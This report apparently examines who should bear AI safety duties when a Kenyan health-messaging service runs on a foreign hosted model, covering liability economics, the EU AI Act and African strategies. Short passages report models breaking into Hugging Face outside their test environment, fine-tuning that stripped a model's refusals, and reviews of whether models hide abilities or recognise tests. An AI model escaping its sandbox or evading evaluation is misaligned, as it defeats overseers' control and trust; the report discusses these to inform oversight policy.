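# Who is responsible for AI safety when the model is foreign and local oversight is weak

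## What are providers and deployers, and when is oversight capacity thin?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank, clinic or ministry typically rents a general-purpose model from the company that trained it, often in another country, and builds its own service on top. When that service gives dangerous advice or leaks personal data, the fault may lie with the company that made the model, the organisation that offered it to the public, or both. A well-equipped regulator can investigate and decide who is at fault. In much of Africa, though, the state has few ways to inspect such a service and even fewer to act against the foreign company that made the model.

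A *provider* is an organisation that develops an AI model and offers it to others. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own service and is accountable to the people the service affects. Google and OpenAI are providers; a hospital that runs a chatbot on one of their models is a deployer. The model is often a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level available. How much control the provider keeps depends on how it delivers the model. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can log, change or cut off its use. An *open-weight model* is released as files that anyone can download and run without further involvement from the provider.

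Kenya's data regulator divides these roles more finely. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the developer, which builds or substantially modifies a system, from the provider, which makes it available to others "directly or through an intermediary". Under that wording, a cloud company that resells another company's model is a provider. The guidance also defines the "user" as the person who operates the system under the deployer's authority, such as a nurse or a loan officer.

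These labels describe activities, so one organisation can hold several. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit with offices in Nairobi, is a deployer because it runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. It is also a provider. According to the Canadian research funder IDRC, it built a Swahili health model called UlizaLlama, and according to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*, it released the model behind the service for others to adapt. A clinic in Tanzania that adapted and used that model would be a deployer, with Jacaranda as its foreign provider. Jacaranda has a provider too. MIT Solve, a programme that backs social ventures, lists PROMPTS as running on an adapted version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

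### A Kenyan health-messaging service

A hypothetical non-profit in Nairobi answers 2,000 questions a day from pregnant women and new mothers, by text message, in Swahili and English. Its service is smaller than PROMPTS and depends on a frontier model that an American company hosts.

Suppose a woman near Kisumu, eight months pregnant, texts in Swahili that she has a headache and blurred vision. Both can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The mobile network carries her message to the non-profit's server in Nairobi. Software there attaches the non-profit's standing instructions (reply in the language of the question, follow the national guidelines, pass danger signs to a nurse) and forwards everything to the model, which runs in a data centre in Ireland. The model replies within seconds, and the software in Nairobi either texts the reply to the woman or places it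 in a nurse's queue.

| Part in the chain | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | The American company | United States |
| Hosts it | A cloud firm that rents machines to the American company | Ireland |
| Sells access | The American company, on its standard terms | United States |
| Configures the service | The non-profit's engineers | Kenya |
| Uses it at work | Nurses and help-desk staff | Kenya |
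| Lives with the answers | The women, their babies and their families | Kenya |

The American company is the provider and the non-profit is the deployer. The cloud firm only rents out machines. If it had sold the model to the non-profit, it would also be a provider under the Kenyan guidance.

PROMPTS answers about 70% of questions by AI alone and escalates the rest, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds it. At that rate, the invented service would send roughly 1,400 replies a day that no nurse had read. If one in a hundred of those were wrong, patients would receive 14 wrong answers a day.

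Everyone a wrong answer could hurt is in Kenya, but the training records, the provider's own test results and the ability to change the model are in the United States. An inspector visiting the Nairobi office would find the standing instructions, the message logs and a contract, but not the model.

### What oversight capacity consists of

*Oversight capacity* is a state's practical ability to inspect AI systems, decide cases and enforce its orders. A regulator handling a complaint about the reply to the woman near Kisumu would need the legal power to demand answers, staff able to read the logs and test the model in Swahili, and money to retain them. It would also need technical access to the model and the provider's records, and leverage, meaning something the company would lose by refusing. A serious gap in any one of these can stall the case.

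Kenya's legislation illustrates how much the components of oversight capacity can differ. The Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a digest of a bill before the Senate, sets out broad legal powers. A new AI Commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, require information from providers, summon witnesses and impose fines. Health care would count as high-risk, and both providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks before deployment. The bill was still a proposal in mid-June, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). However, the data protection commissioner can already inspect, audit and fine wherever an AI system processes personal data.

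The Commissioner could appoint deputies and other officers, with pay set on the advice of the state's salaries commission. Funding would depend on allocations from the National Assembly, along with grants and donations. Creating these posts does not ensure that qualified people are available to fill them. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries, describes skills shortages that hamper regulators and that emigration makes worse. According to the paper, most countries have bodies with a relevant mandate, such as data protection authorities and telecoms regulators, but those bodies have limited technical ability to assess risks specific to AI.

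A regulator's technical access to a model depends partly on how the provider delivers it. A regulator with engineers and computers could download an open-weight model and test it at its own pace. It can query a hosted model as a customer, but it cannot see the training data, internal test results or server logs unless the provider shares them. Independent audits might supply some of the missing information, but they are scarce.

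The bill's penalties would also give regulators little leverage over foreign providers. Breaching its disclosure duties would carry a fine of at most one million shillings, roughly 8,000 US dollars, or up to six months in prison. The European Union can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its own AI transparency rules, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A prison term is also a more remote threat to a director in San Francisco than to one in Nairobi. As the digest words it, the offence of skipping a risk assessment applies to whoever "deploys" the system, although providers also have a duty to make the assessment. In the invented case, the bill would therefore put the most pressure on the non-profit.

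Kenya could threaten to bar the American company from its market, but barring it would also cut off the service the women rely on. The Nairobi workshop listed a few other options for systems run from abroad, mainly taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access. The OECD calls the available measures "limited".

This is why a country can have a statute but lack staff, budgets, access and leverage. A parliament passes a law once and can borrow much of the text from elsewhere, but staff and budgets need renewing every year. Access and leverage depend on a company outside the country's jurisdiction that may earn very little there.

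### What the Global Index on Responsible AI measured

The broadest comparison of countries is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. It assessed 135 countries on 17 policy topics, including safety, redress, impact assessments and public procurement. Between the first and second editions, the average number of topics on which a country had policy rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South (defined in the index as the economies the UN lists as developing) and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North.

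Where a framework covered a topic in a Southern country, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the North. Each case is one topic in one country, so a single broad strategy can count as many cases, and the percentages are not shares of documents. The index recorded 76 gains in enforceability between its two editions, nine of them in the South.

The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 67 Northern gains, because the index credits that one law to each of 21 member states. Without it, the North would have 16 gains to the South's nine. The South would still be well behind, since it has 98 of the 135 countries, but much of the apparent contrast between Northern countries passing laws and Southern countries writing strategies comes from the EU law.

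The index also looked for signs that governments had acted on their frameworks, and found them in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the South. The action was often modest. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to put a framework into practice, while only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 a system for monitoring and evaluation. (Elsewhere the same publication gives 29 and 25, so the exact counts deserve little weight.)

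Researchers in each country answered up to 382 questions using public evidence dated between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team reviewed their answers. In the index's score out of 100, government policy counts for 60%, civil-society activity for 10%, and "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law and data protection, which come from existing datasets, for 30%. The index then lowers the scores of governments that researchers credibly linked to uses such as mass biometric surveillance. Kenya's five dimension scores average 41.18, which is multiplied by 0.96 for one category of documented misuse, giving a final score of 39.53.

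The weighting makes the ranking an unreliable comparison of regulators. Nigeria ranks first in Africa with 45.93, while South Africa scores 29.68. On enabling conditions alone, South Africa scores 62.72 and Nigeria 41.76. Nigeria leads overall because it has written far more AI policy, but that is not the same as being able to make a foreign company comply.

The index's method has other limits. It does not assess companies or individual AI systems, so it cannot show whether a given American model is safe in Swahili. It gives a "binding" rule the same points whether or not anyone enforces it. Governments that publish little may appear to do less than they actually do, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may receive more findings of misuse because more information about them is public. The evidence ends in September 2025, before Kenya's bill and the data commissioner's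 guidance.

The index's forewords give somewhat different accounts of what holds the South back. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that such countries lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. He rejects the usual talk of a capacity deficit, pointing out that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the South. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme gives a longer list that includes bargaining power alongside infrastructure, financing and technical evaluation capacity. The difference matters in practice because training regulators does little to increase a country's bargaining power. Opp's list seems to fit the Kenyan example better. An 8,000-dollar fine will not sway a large American company, but even if the company cooperated fully, the regulator would need someone who could understand what it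 sent.

### Variation within Africa, and Europe's own shortages

The 39 African countries in the index average 21.79, with scores ranging from 4.04 in South Sudan to 45.93 in Nigeria. Kenya ranks third on the continent, behind Nigeria and Egypt, and fiftieth in the world. The invented messaging service therefore operates in one of the better-placed countries, with a data regulator that has published detailed guidance on AI and takes complaints. In South Sudan, which scores zero for AI policy, the same service could run on the same model with much less oversight.

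Wealthy jurisdictions can also lack oversight capacity. EU rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). From that date, the European Commission's AI Office could demand documents and access to models, order changes and fine providers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

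Member states have been slower. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The following March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, found that by mid-June nine states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires and six had designated none. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August. In October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

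These states' "binding" rules raise the Northern figures in the index, which is another reason not to equate having a statute with supervision. But Europe mainly lacks people and preparation, which funding can fix within a few years. The AI Office can already order a model off a market that no large provider would willingly give up. Kenya would still lack that leverage if it hired 36 evaluators of its own.

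## Which safety tasks can each party carry out?

Kenyan authorities can enforce safety duties against the non-profit in Nairobi far more easily than against its American provider. But a duty does little if the party that bears it cannot carry it out. Whether a party can do so depends on its control over the relevant part of the system, the information it has, and the cost.

### Eight tasks in the messaging service

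Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The provider can run these tests before release, on versions without the usual safeguards, with specialists in biology and security. The non-profit receives only the finished version, and 40 customers repeating the same tests would learn little. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also the provider's job. The non-profit can add instructions ("never recommend a dose") and filter the replies, but a persistent user can often get around the instructions.

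Both parties can monitor misuse, because each has information the other lacks. The provider can compare traffic across customers and notice one person spreading suspicious requests over 50 accounts. The non-profit can see which phone number sent each message and notice that one number sent 400 in a night. However, a provider can neglect its monitoring without customers noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. The episode is not evidence about ordinary customers' traffic, but outsiders learned of it from the company's own report.

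Testing a model in a local language requires work from both the deployer and the provider. The non-profit has thousands of real questions, full of slang and mixed Swahili and English, and nurses who can mark the answers. The provider can test every new version on those questions before release and retrain the model if it does badly. If the non-profit finds that a hosted model misunderstands a common word for swelling, it can work around the problem or report it, but it cannot correct the model.

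The deployer chooses how the model is used. A provider can forbid some uses by contract, but it may not know that a customer is using its model in a maternity service. The non-profit decides whether the AI answers questions about bleeding or only about clinic opening hours, and that decision may matter more for safety than any test.

It can also carry out human review, but this takes a lot of staff time. If a nurse spent two minutes on each of the 1,400 replies that now go out unread each day, the work would take about 47 hours, or six eight-hour shifts. If only one reply in ten concerned symptoms and nurses read just those, it would take under five hours a day.

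The women text a Kenyan number, so only the non-profit can easily tell them that a machine wrote the reply. It will also usually hear of an accident first. Suppose the AI reassures the woman with blurred vision and she later collapses. The non-profit can phone her family, retrieve the messages and stop AI replies about headaches within minutes. It cannot tell whether a recent change to the model caused the error, or whether a clinic in Kampala has had the same one, but the provider could find out if someone reports the case.

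The table below shows which safety tasks each party can carry out for a hosted model. The last column covers open-weight models that a deployer runs on its own machines.

| Task | Control | Information | Cheaper means | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, before release |
| Refusal training | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider at release; the deployer can alter or remove it |
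| Misuse monitoring | Both | Provider on patterns across customers, deployer on individual users | Each for its own part | Deployer alone |
| Local-language testing | Both can test, only the provider can retrain | Mostly deployer | Provider, using deployers' questions | Both can test and retrain |
| Choice of use | Deployer, within the contract | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Human review | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
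| User notice | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Incident handling | Deployer for the service, provider for the model | Split between them | Deployer for first response, provider for a lasting fix | Deployer; the provider can publish a fix but not install it |

### The least-cost avoider

Law and economics has a principle for dividing this kind of responsibility. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party, the *least-cost avoider*, then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

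Suppose a good set of Swahili health tests costs $60,000, mostly for clinicians to write questions and mark answers. The provider could commission the tests once for that price. If 40 deployers each commissioned their own, they would spend $2.4 million in total, and most of the extra $2.34 million would pay for repeated work. But suppose the model's reply tells a woman to ring a particular clinic. A member of the non-profit's staff can check the number with a two-minute call, while the provider would have to keep track of clinic numbers in every country where it has customers. In practice, only the deployer can do this check. A rule that made one party answerable for the whole reply would therefore assign one of these two precautions to the wrong party.

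The 40 deployers could instead share a single set of tests for $1,500 each. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement no matter whom the law first holds liable. These deployers are far from meeting that condition, because each gains by waiting for the others to pay, and a small non-profit buying on standard terms has little chance of negotiating with a frontier company.

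The party that can take a precaution most cheaply may still lose money by taking it. If the 40 deployers together bring the provider $40,000 a year, a duty to spend $60,000 on Swahili tests gives it a reason to stop serving them. The tests might prevent far more than $60,000 of harm, but patients and deployers would get the benefit. Placing the duty on the provider works best where the provider wants to keep the market or someone else helps to pay.

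### Deployers that cannot pay damages

Liability also deters only those with something to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person or organisation is *judgment-proof* when it has too little money to pay what a court might order, so it doesn't bear the full cost of the harm it causes.

Suppose a serious failure of the messaging service would cause $500,000 of harm, and the non-profit has $30,000. Having a clinician review replies about danger signs would cost $8,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such a failure from 5% to 1%. The review would reduce expected harm by 4% of $500,000, or $20,000 a year, which is well above its cost. But the non-profit can lose at most $30,000, so its own expected saving is 4% of that, or $1,200 a year. On financial grounds alone, it would skip the review.

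More generally, a precaution costing *c* that lowers the probability of harm *h* from *p₀* to *p₁* is worthwhile when *c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *h*. An organisation with assets *A* has a financial reason to take it only when *c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × min(*h*, *A*). In the example, the non-profit would need assets of at least $200,000. Under a negligence rule, where a deployer that has taken proper care owes nothing, $160,000 would be enough, because the precaution would remove the entire 5% risk of paying. Both amounts are well above $30,000.

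A maternal-health charity has other reasons to be careful, including its staff's concern for patients and its reputation with funders, so these calculations probably overstate the problem for it. They may be more accurate for a thinly funded lending app. Shavell later examined minimum-asset rules and compulsory insurance as remedies. Both could keep small deployers out of the market, and insurers would need a way to price the risk. A regulator can also require the review directly, whatever the deployer's assets, but it then needs inspectors to check whether deployers are doing it.

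Distance can also make a provider with billions in the bank nearly judgment-proof. If Kenyan claimants have a one-in-fifty chance of collecting from a company in California, a $500,000 liability gives that company about as much reason to take care as a $10,000 bill it is certain to pay.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility in more detail, by role and risk. It applies to companies that put models or systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It would not ordinarily cover a service for women in Kenya, but it shows one way to split the tasks.

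The Act defines "provider" more broadly than this report has so far. The American company would be the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*. If the non-profit operated in Europe, it would normally be the provider of an *AI system*, because it builds the system on that model and puts it into service under its own name. It would also be the system's deployer. A clinic that merely subscribed to the finished service would be a deployer but not a provider.

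Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set duties for model providers that roughly match the tasks only a model's maker can carry out. Under Article 53, the American company must document how it trained and tested the model, give companies building on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. For models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

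Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they see a serious risk, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when certain systems make or help make decisions about them.

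*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) explains that, under Article 25 of the Act, a company can take on a provider's responsibilities by putting its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifying it or changing its intended purpose. For example, a clinic that bought a general office chatbot and used it to triage emergency patients would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with the associated testing and documentation duties.

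As of early December 2026, many of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, but Okoro and Radeljić's list of the rules that took effect then is out of date because it includes the high-risk requirements.

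| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, copyright policy and EU representative (Articles 53–54) | General-purpose model provider | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Evaluation, incident reporting and security for systemic-risk models (Article 55) | General-purpose model provider | Same dates |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | System provider | 2 August 2026 |
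| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and on child abuse material (Article 5) | Both, on different conditions | 2 December 2026 |
| Change of role, and deployers' duties for high-risk systems (Articles 25–26) | The new provider; the deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as some medical software |

At present, the Act binds the model's maker more fully than the hospital using a high-risk system. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market will generally be exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A European hospital could therefore use an older triage tool for some time before Article 26 applied.

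The new ban on sexual images follows each party's degree of control unusually closely. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them, so a shop that makes product pictures with a poorly protected image generator is not responsible for the missing safeguards.

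The July amendment also specifies that when a company takes over an original provider's role under Article 25, the original provider must supply it with technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that did so anyway would have the provider's duties without a right to that information or access. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will give. Once the article applies, either the original provider or the model supplier can be fined for breaching its obligation.

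### When the deployer changes the model or runs it alone

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on one's own examples, such as patients' past questions and the nurses' answers. It gives the deployer some of the control over the model's behaviour. After fine-tuning, the provider's earlier test results no longer describe the exact model in use, and often only the deployer knows what went into the new training.

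Under EU rules, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if the change is very large. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other models.

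A small health organisation will use far less computation than that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, one pass over 50,000 examples of 200 tokens each takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 20,000 times as many.

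Yet very little training can undo a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less. Providers have improved their defences since, so current hosted models may respond differently. Even so, computing power is a poor measure of who controls safety. A non-profit could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, yet use too little computing power to count as a provider under the Commission's threshold.

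The Act sets no such number for complete systems. Anyone who makes a "substantial" modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Okoro and Radeljić list what counts as substantial among the questions that still need careful interpretation. A sensible deployer would repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, whatever its legal role.

A deployer that uses an open-weight model takes on more of the safety work. PROMPTS, the Kenyan service, is one such deployer and uses an adapted version of Google's Gemma. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines can keep a version that works, test it as often as it likes and keep patients' messages away from the provider. It also becomes solely responsible for watching for misuse and installing corrections. If Google found a dangerous flaw in a released model, it could publish a better one, but it could not withdraw every copy.

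The original provider keeps the duties that arise before release, since nobody can recall the files afterwards. The European Union's ban on sexual images takes this into account by making what counts as reasonable correction depend on how the provider distributes the system, including open-source release. However, the AI Act largely exempts providers of models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties in Article 53, unless the model carries systemic risk. An organisation that uses an open model may therefore take on more safety work while receiving less information from the provider.

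### What a specialist evaluator could confirm

Outside experts can verify only part of what a provider does, even when a frontier company hosts the model. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models as of July 2026. The part on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

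Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

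The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions. Some examples the company had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A Kenyan official with only the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

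Fuller access led to a more specific disagreement. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI's contribution to AI research. Such access evidently helps, but Anthropic granted it by agreement, and a regulator with little leverage might not get the same.

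Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. A deployer in Nairobi could not measure this itself, even with access to the model, but it could ask whether a qualified outsider had examined the model, how much that outsider saw and whether the provider could block publication of the findings.

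None of METR's work would establish whether a model recognises pre-eclampsia in Swahili, and few people do that kind of checking. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across the Global South in ten years, and found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa. They work with Eticas, which conducts such audits and would benefit from more demand, but they list the cases they counted, so others can correct the tally. Deployers can also deny auditors access, which prevented Amnesty International from completing an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

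### Should most of the burden fall on deployers or providers?

One argument for placing most duties on deployers is that they know the setting. The non-profit chose to use AI for pregnancy advice, knows its patients, and can change the service quickly. A company with millions of customers cannot foresee every use of a general model, just as a maker of database software cannot check every hospital record. A local deployer also has an address, staff and often a licence in the country, so the regulator can act against it. If small countries place heavy duties on model makers, those companies may stop selling there.

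The deployer is easy to reach, but that gives it no more control over the model. A fine might make the non-profit withdraw a dangerous service, but the non-profit cannot retrain a hosted model. Okoro and Radeljić also point out that customers outside the EU may not get complete information from a vendor because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. Deployers who must assess a model without that information tend to fill in a form that repeats the provider's marketing. A provider's threat to withdraw should be taken seriously, but it is much less credible if the provider only has to share existing test results than if it has to create a new test suite for every language.

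The argument for giving the provider most of the responsibility is that it controls the model, so one correction can protect patients in 40 services. It also has the engineers and the money. Making it pay for harm would give it a reason to discourage risky uses or charge more for them. But a deployer that pays nothing for harm has less reason to pay for nurses or check a referral number. It can also be hard to collect damages from a company abroad. If a law puts every duty on a provider against which nobody can enforce it, patients may have less protection than under a law that requires a little of the local deployer.

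Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh question the choice itself in their 2023 paper *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They argue that several organisations linked by flows of data often jointly produce what an AI service does, so examining one of them in isolation can miss the cause of a failure. Each organisation can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". For example, the non-profit knows what it sends to the American company but not who prepared the model's training data, and the company doesn't know what happened to the woman who received the reply. They also warn that chains crossing borders let companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules.

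Their analysis fits the pre-eclampsia case well. The model might have misunderstood the Swahili, the non-profit's software might have failed to pass a danger sign to a nurse, and either safeguard, had it worked, might have prevented the injury. But when responsibility is shared, each organisation can blame another, leaving the patient with nobody to claim from. Joint liability is one way to avoid this. The injured woman can claim the full amount from either party, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. She could therefore sue the non-profit in Nairobi. The non-profit would then have to pursue the provider's share abroad, under a contract that the provider wrote. If the non-profit had only $30,000, most of her claim would still go unpaid.

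## What do African Union and national AI strategies say about responsibility?

African governments have written a good deal about AI in recent years, but mostly in strategies and policies. These set out for ministries what the government intends to do and can name the office that should write a rule, but they do not bind companies until someone turns them into a statute, regulation or contract. A court in Nairobi could settle the injured woman's claim more easily if a law had already assigned each precaution to the non-profit or to the American company.

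### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* covers the most countries. Ministers from the AU's 55 member states adopted it in Accra in July 2024. It "calls upon" governments to act and leaves each to "domesticate" it through a national strategy, with no penalty for doing nothing. The AU can also make binding treaties, but the process is slow. Its Malabo Convention on data protection, electronic commerce and cybersecurity dates from 2014 and took effect only in 2023, when a fifteenth state ratified it, according to *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis by Akana and King'ori for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank.

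The strategy asks states to apply their existing laws first, including those on consumer protection, competition and personal data, and then look for gaps. Its examples of possible gaps include standards for public procurement of AI and the approval of AI as a medical device. It also recommends independent institutions that can oversee AI, enforce standards and offer redress. Finally, it recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. The woman near Kisumu could have used such a register to find out where to take her complaint.

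The strategy makes far fewer requests of companies. Its call for action asks the private sector to invest in AI solutions with local innovators and to support Africa's efforts to build datasets, computing power, skills and research. Neither request is a safety duty, and the call doesn't mention testing a model before selling it in Africa, reporting accidents or giving a deployer the information it needs for an impact assessment. Yet the African Union warns that applications developed in other regions are likely to lack contextual relevance and "will not be fit for purpose in Africa".

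One of the strategy's proposals, a regional AI Ethics Board, might cover foreign providers. The board would review applications from research groups that want to develop large new AI systems with a significant potential impact on African societies. A frontier company in California fits that description, but the strategy gives it no reason to apply. An African university seeking a grant would be a more likely applicant.

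Procurement looks more practical. If Kenya's health ministry were buying the messaging service, it could refuse to sign until the bidder produced Swahili test results and a written promise from the model's maker to report serious faults. The American company would have to cooperate or lose the sale, and the ministry would need no new law. The strategy recommends procurement standards "to promote fair, just and inclusive AI" but doesn't discuss safety evidence, so a ministry would have to write those terms itself. The terms also wouldn't cover services that charities and private clinics buy with their own money.

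The AU's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. Phase I, in 2025 and 2026, was for creating governance frameworks and national strategies, raising funds and setting up an advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. There is some evidence of national work during Phase I, such as Kenya's strategy of March 2025, though Kenya might have written it anyway. There is much less evidence of continental results. The AU planned a web dashboard to show progress, but with Phase I nearly over, it is hard to tell from public sources whether the dashboard, the advisory board or the ethics board is operating.

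### Do national strategies name anyone responsible?

When the AU adopted its strategy, six countries had stand-alone AI strategies or policies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Soon afterwards, Akana and King'ori compared several national documents with the continental one, adding Nigeria to the list. They found that the documents shared an interest in global best practice, better datasets, wider adoption of AI and ethical principles that respect human rights. None of these shared features assigns a task to a particular kind of company.

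National documents that name a responsible party tend to name part of the government. Rwanda's 2023 policy and an early draft of Ghana's strategy both proposed a state office for responsible AI. Such an office could coordinate ministries and publish guidance, but it would need statutory powers to demand test results from a provider in California. Nigeria leads Africa in the Global Index on Responsible AI, yet its policy doesn't settle who is responsible. Akana and King'ori cite its strategy mainly for its attention to data.

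Benin's 2023 strategy relies mostly on updating existing institutions and rules. This could bring results sooner than a new AI law because the regulators already exist and know the local hospitals and banks. But it would probably also carry over the limits of the existing rules. For example, a health inspectorate that can close a clinic in Cotonou has no obvious power over the company that supplies the clinic's AI model.

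In 2024 Akana and King'ori listed Ethiopia, Morocco, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa among the countries still developing their AI strategies. The list is now a poor guide to the state of legislation, since Kenya had a full bill less than two years later. But it suggests that Ethiopia and Morocco had not yet started drafting duties for providers and deployers at the time.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April because the draft cited references that did not exist. Whatever produced the references, nobody had checked them before publication. Checking what a system or a colleague has written is one of the easiest safety tasks a deployer has, but a government with far more staff than a small non-profit failed to do it.

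Kenya's national strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims for a robust governance framework and prioritizes health, education and agriculture, according to the University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). EY notes that the strategy also acknowledges that Kenya has no dedicated AI law. The government is therefore encouraging hospitals to adopt AI before deciding who will be responsible for it.

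### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

When Kenya launched the strategy, its ICT minister, William Kabogo, promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. The bill that reached the Senate came from Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, who published it eleven months after the launch, on 19 February 2026. By then there was some pressure from the courts, as the High Court had issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, iAfrica reported. The bill had its first reading on 2 April.

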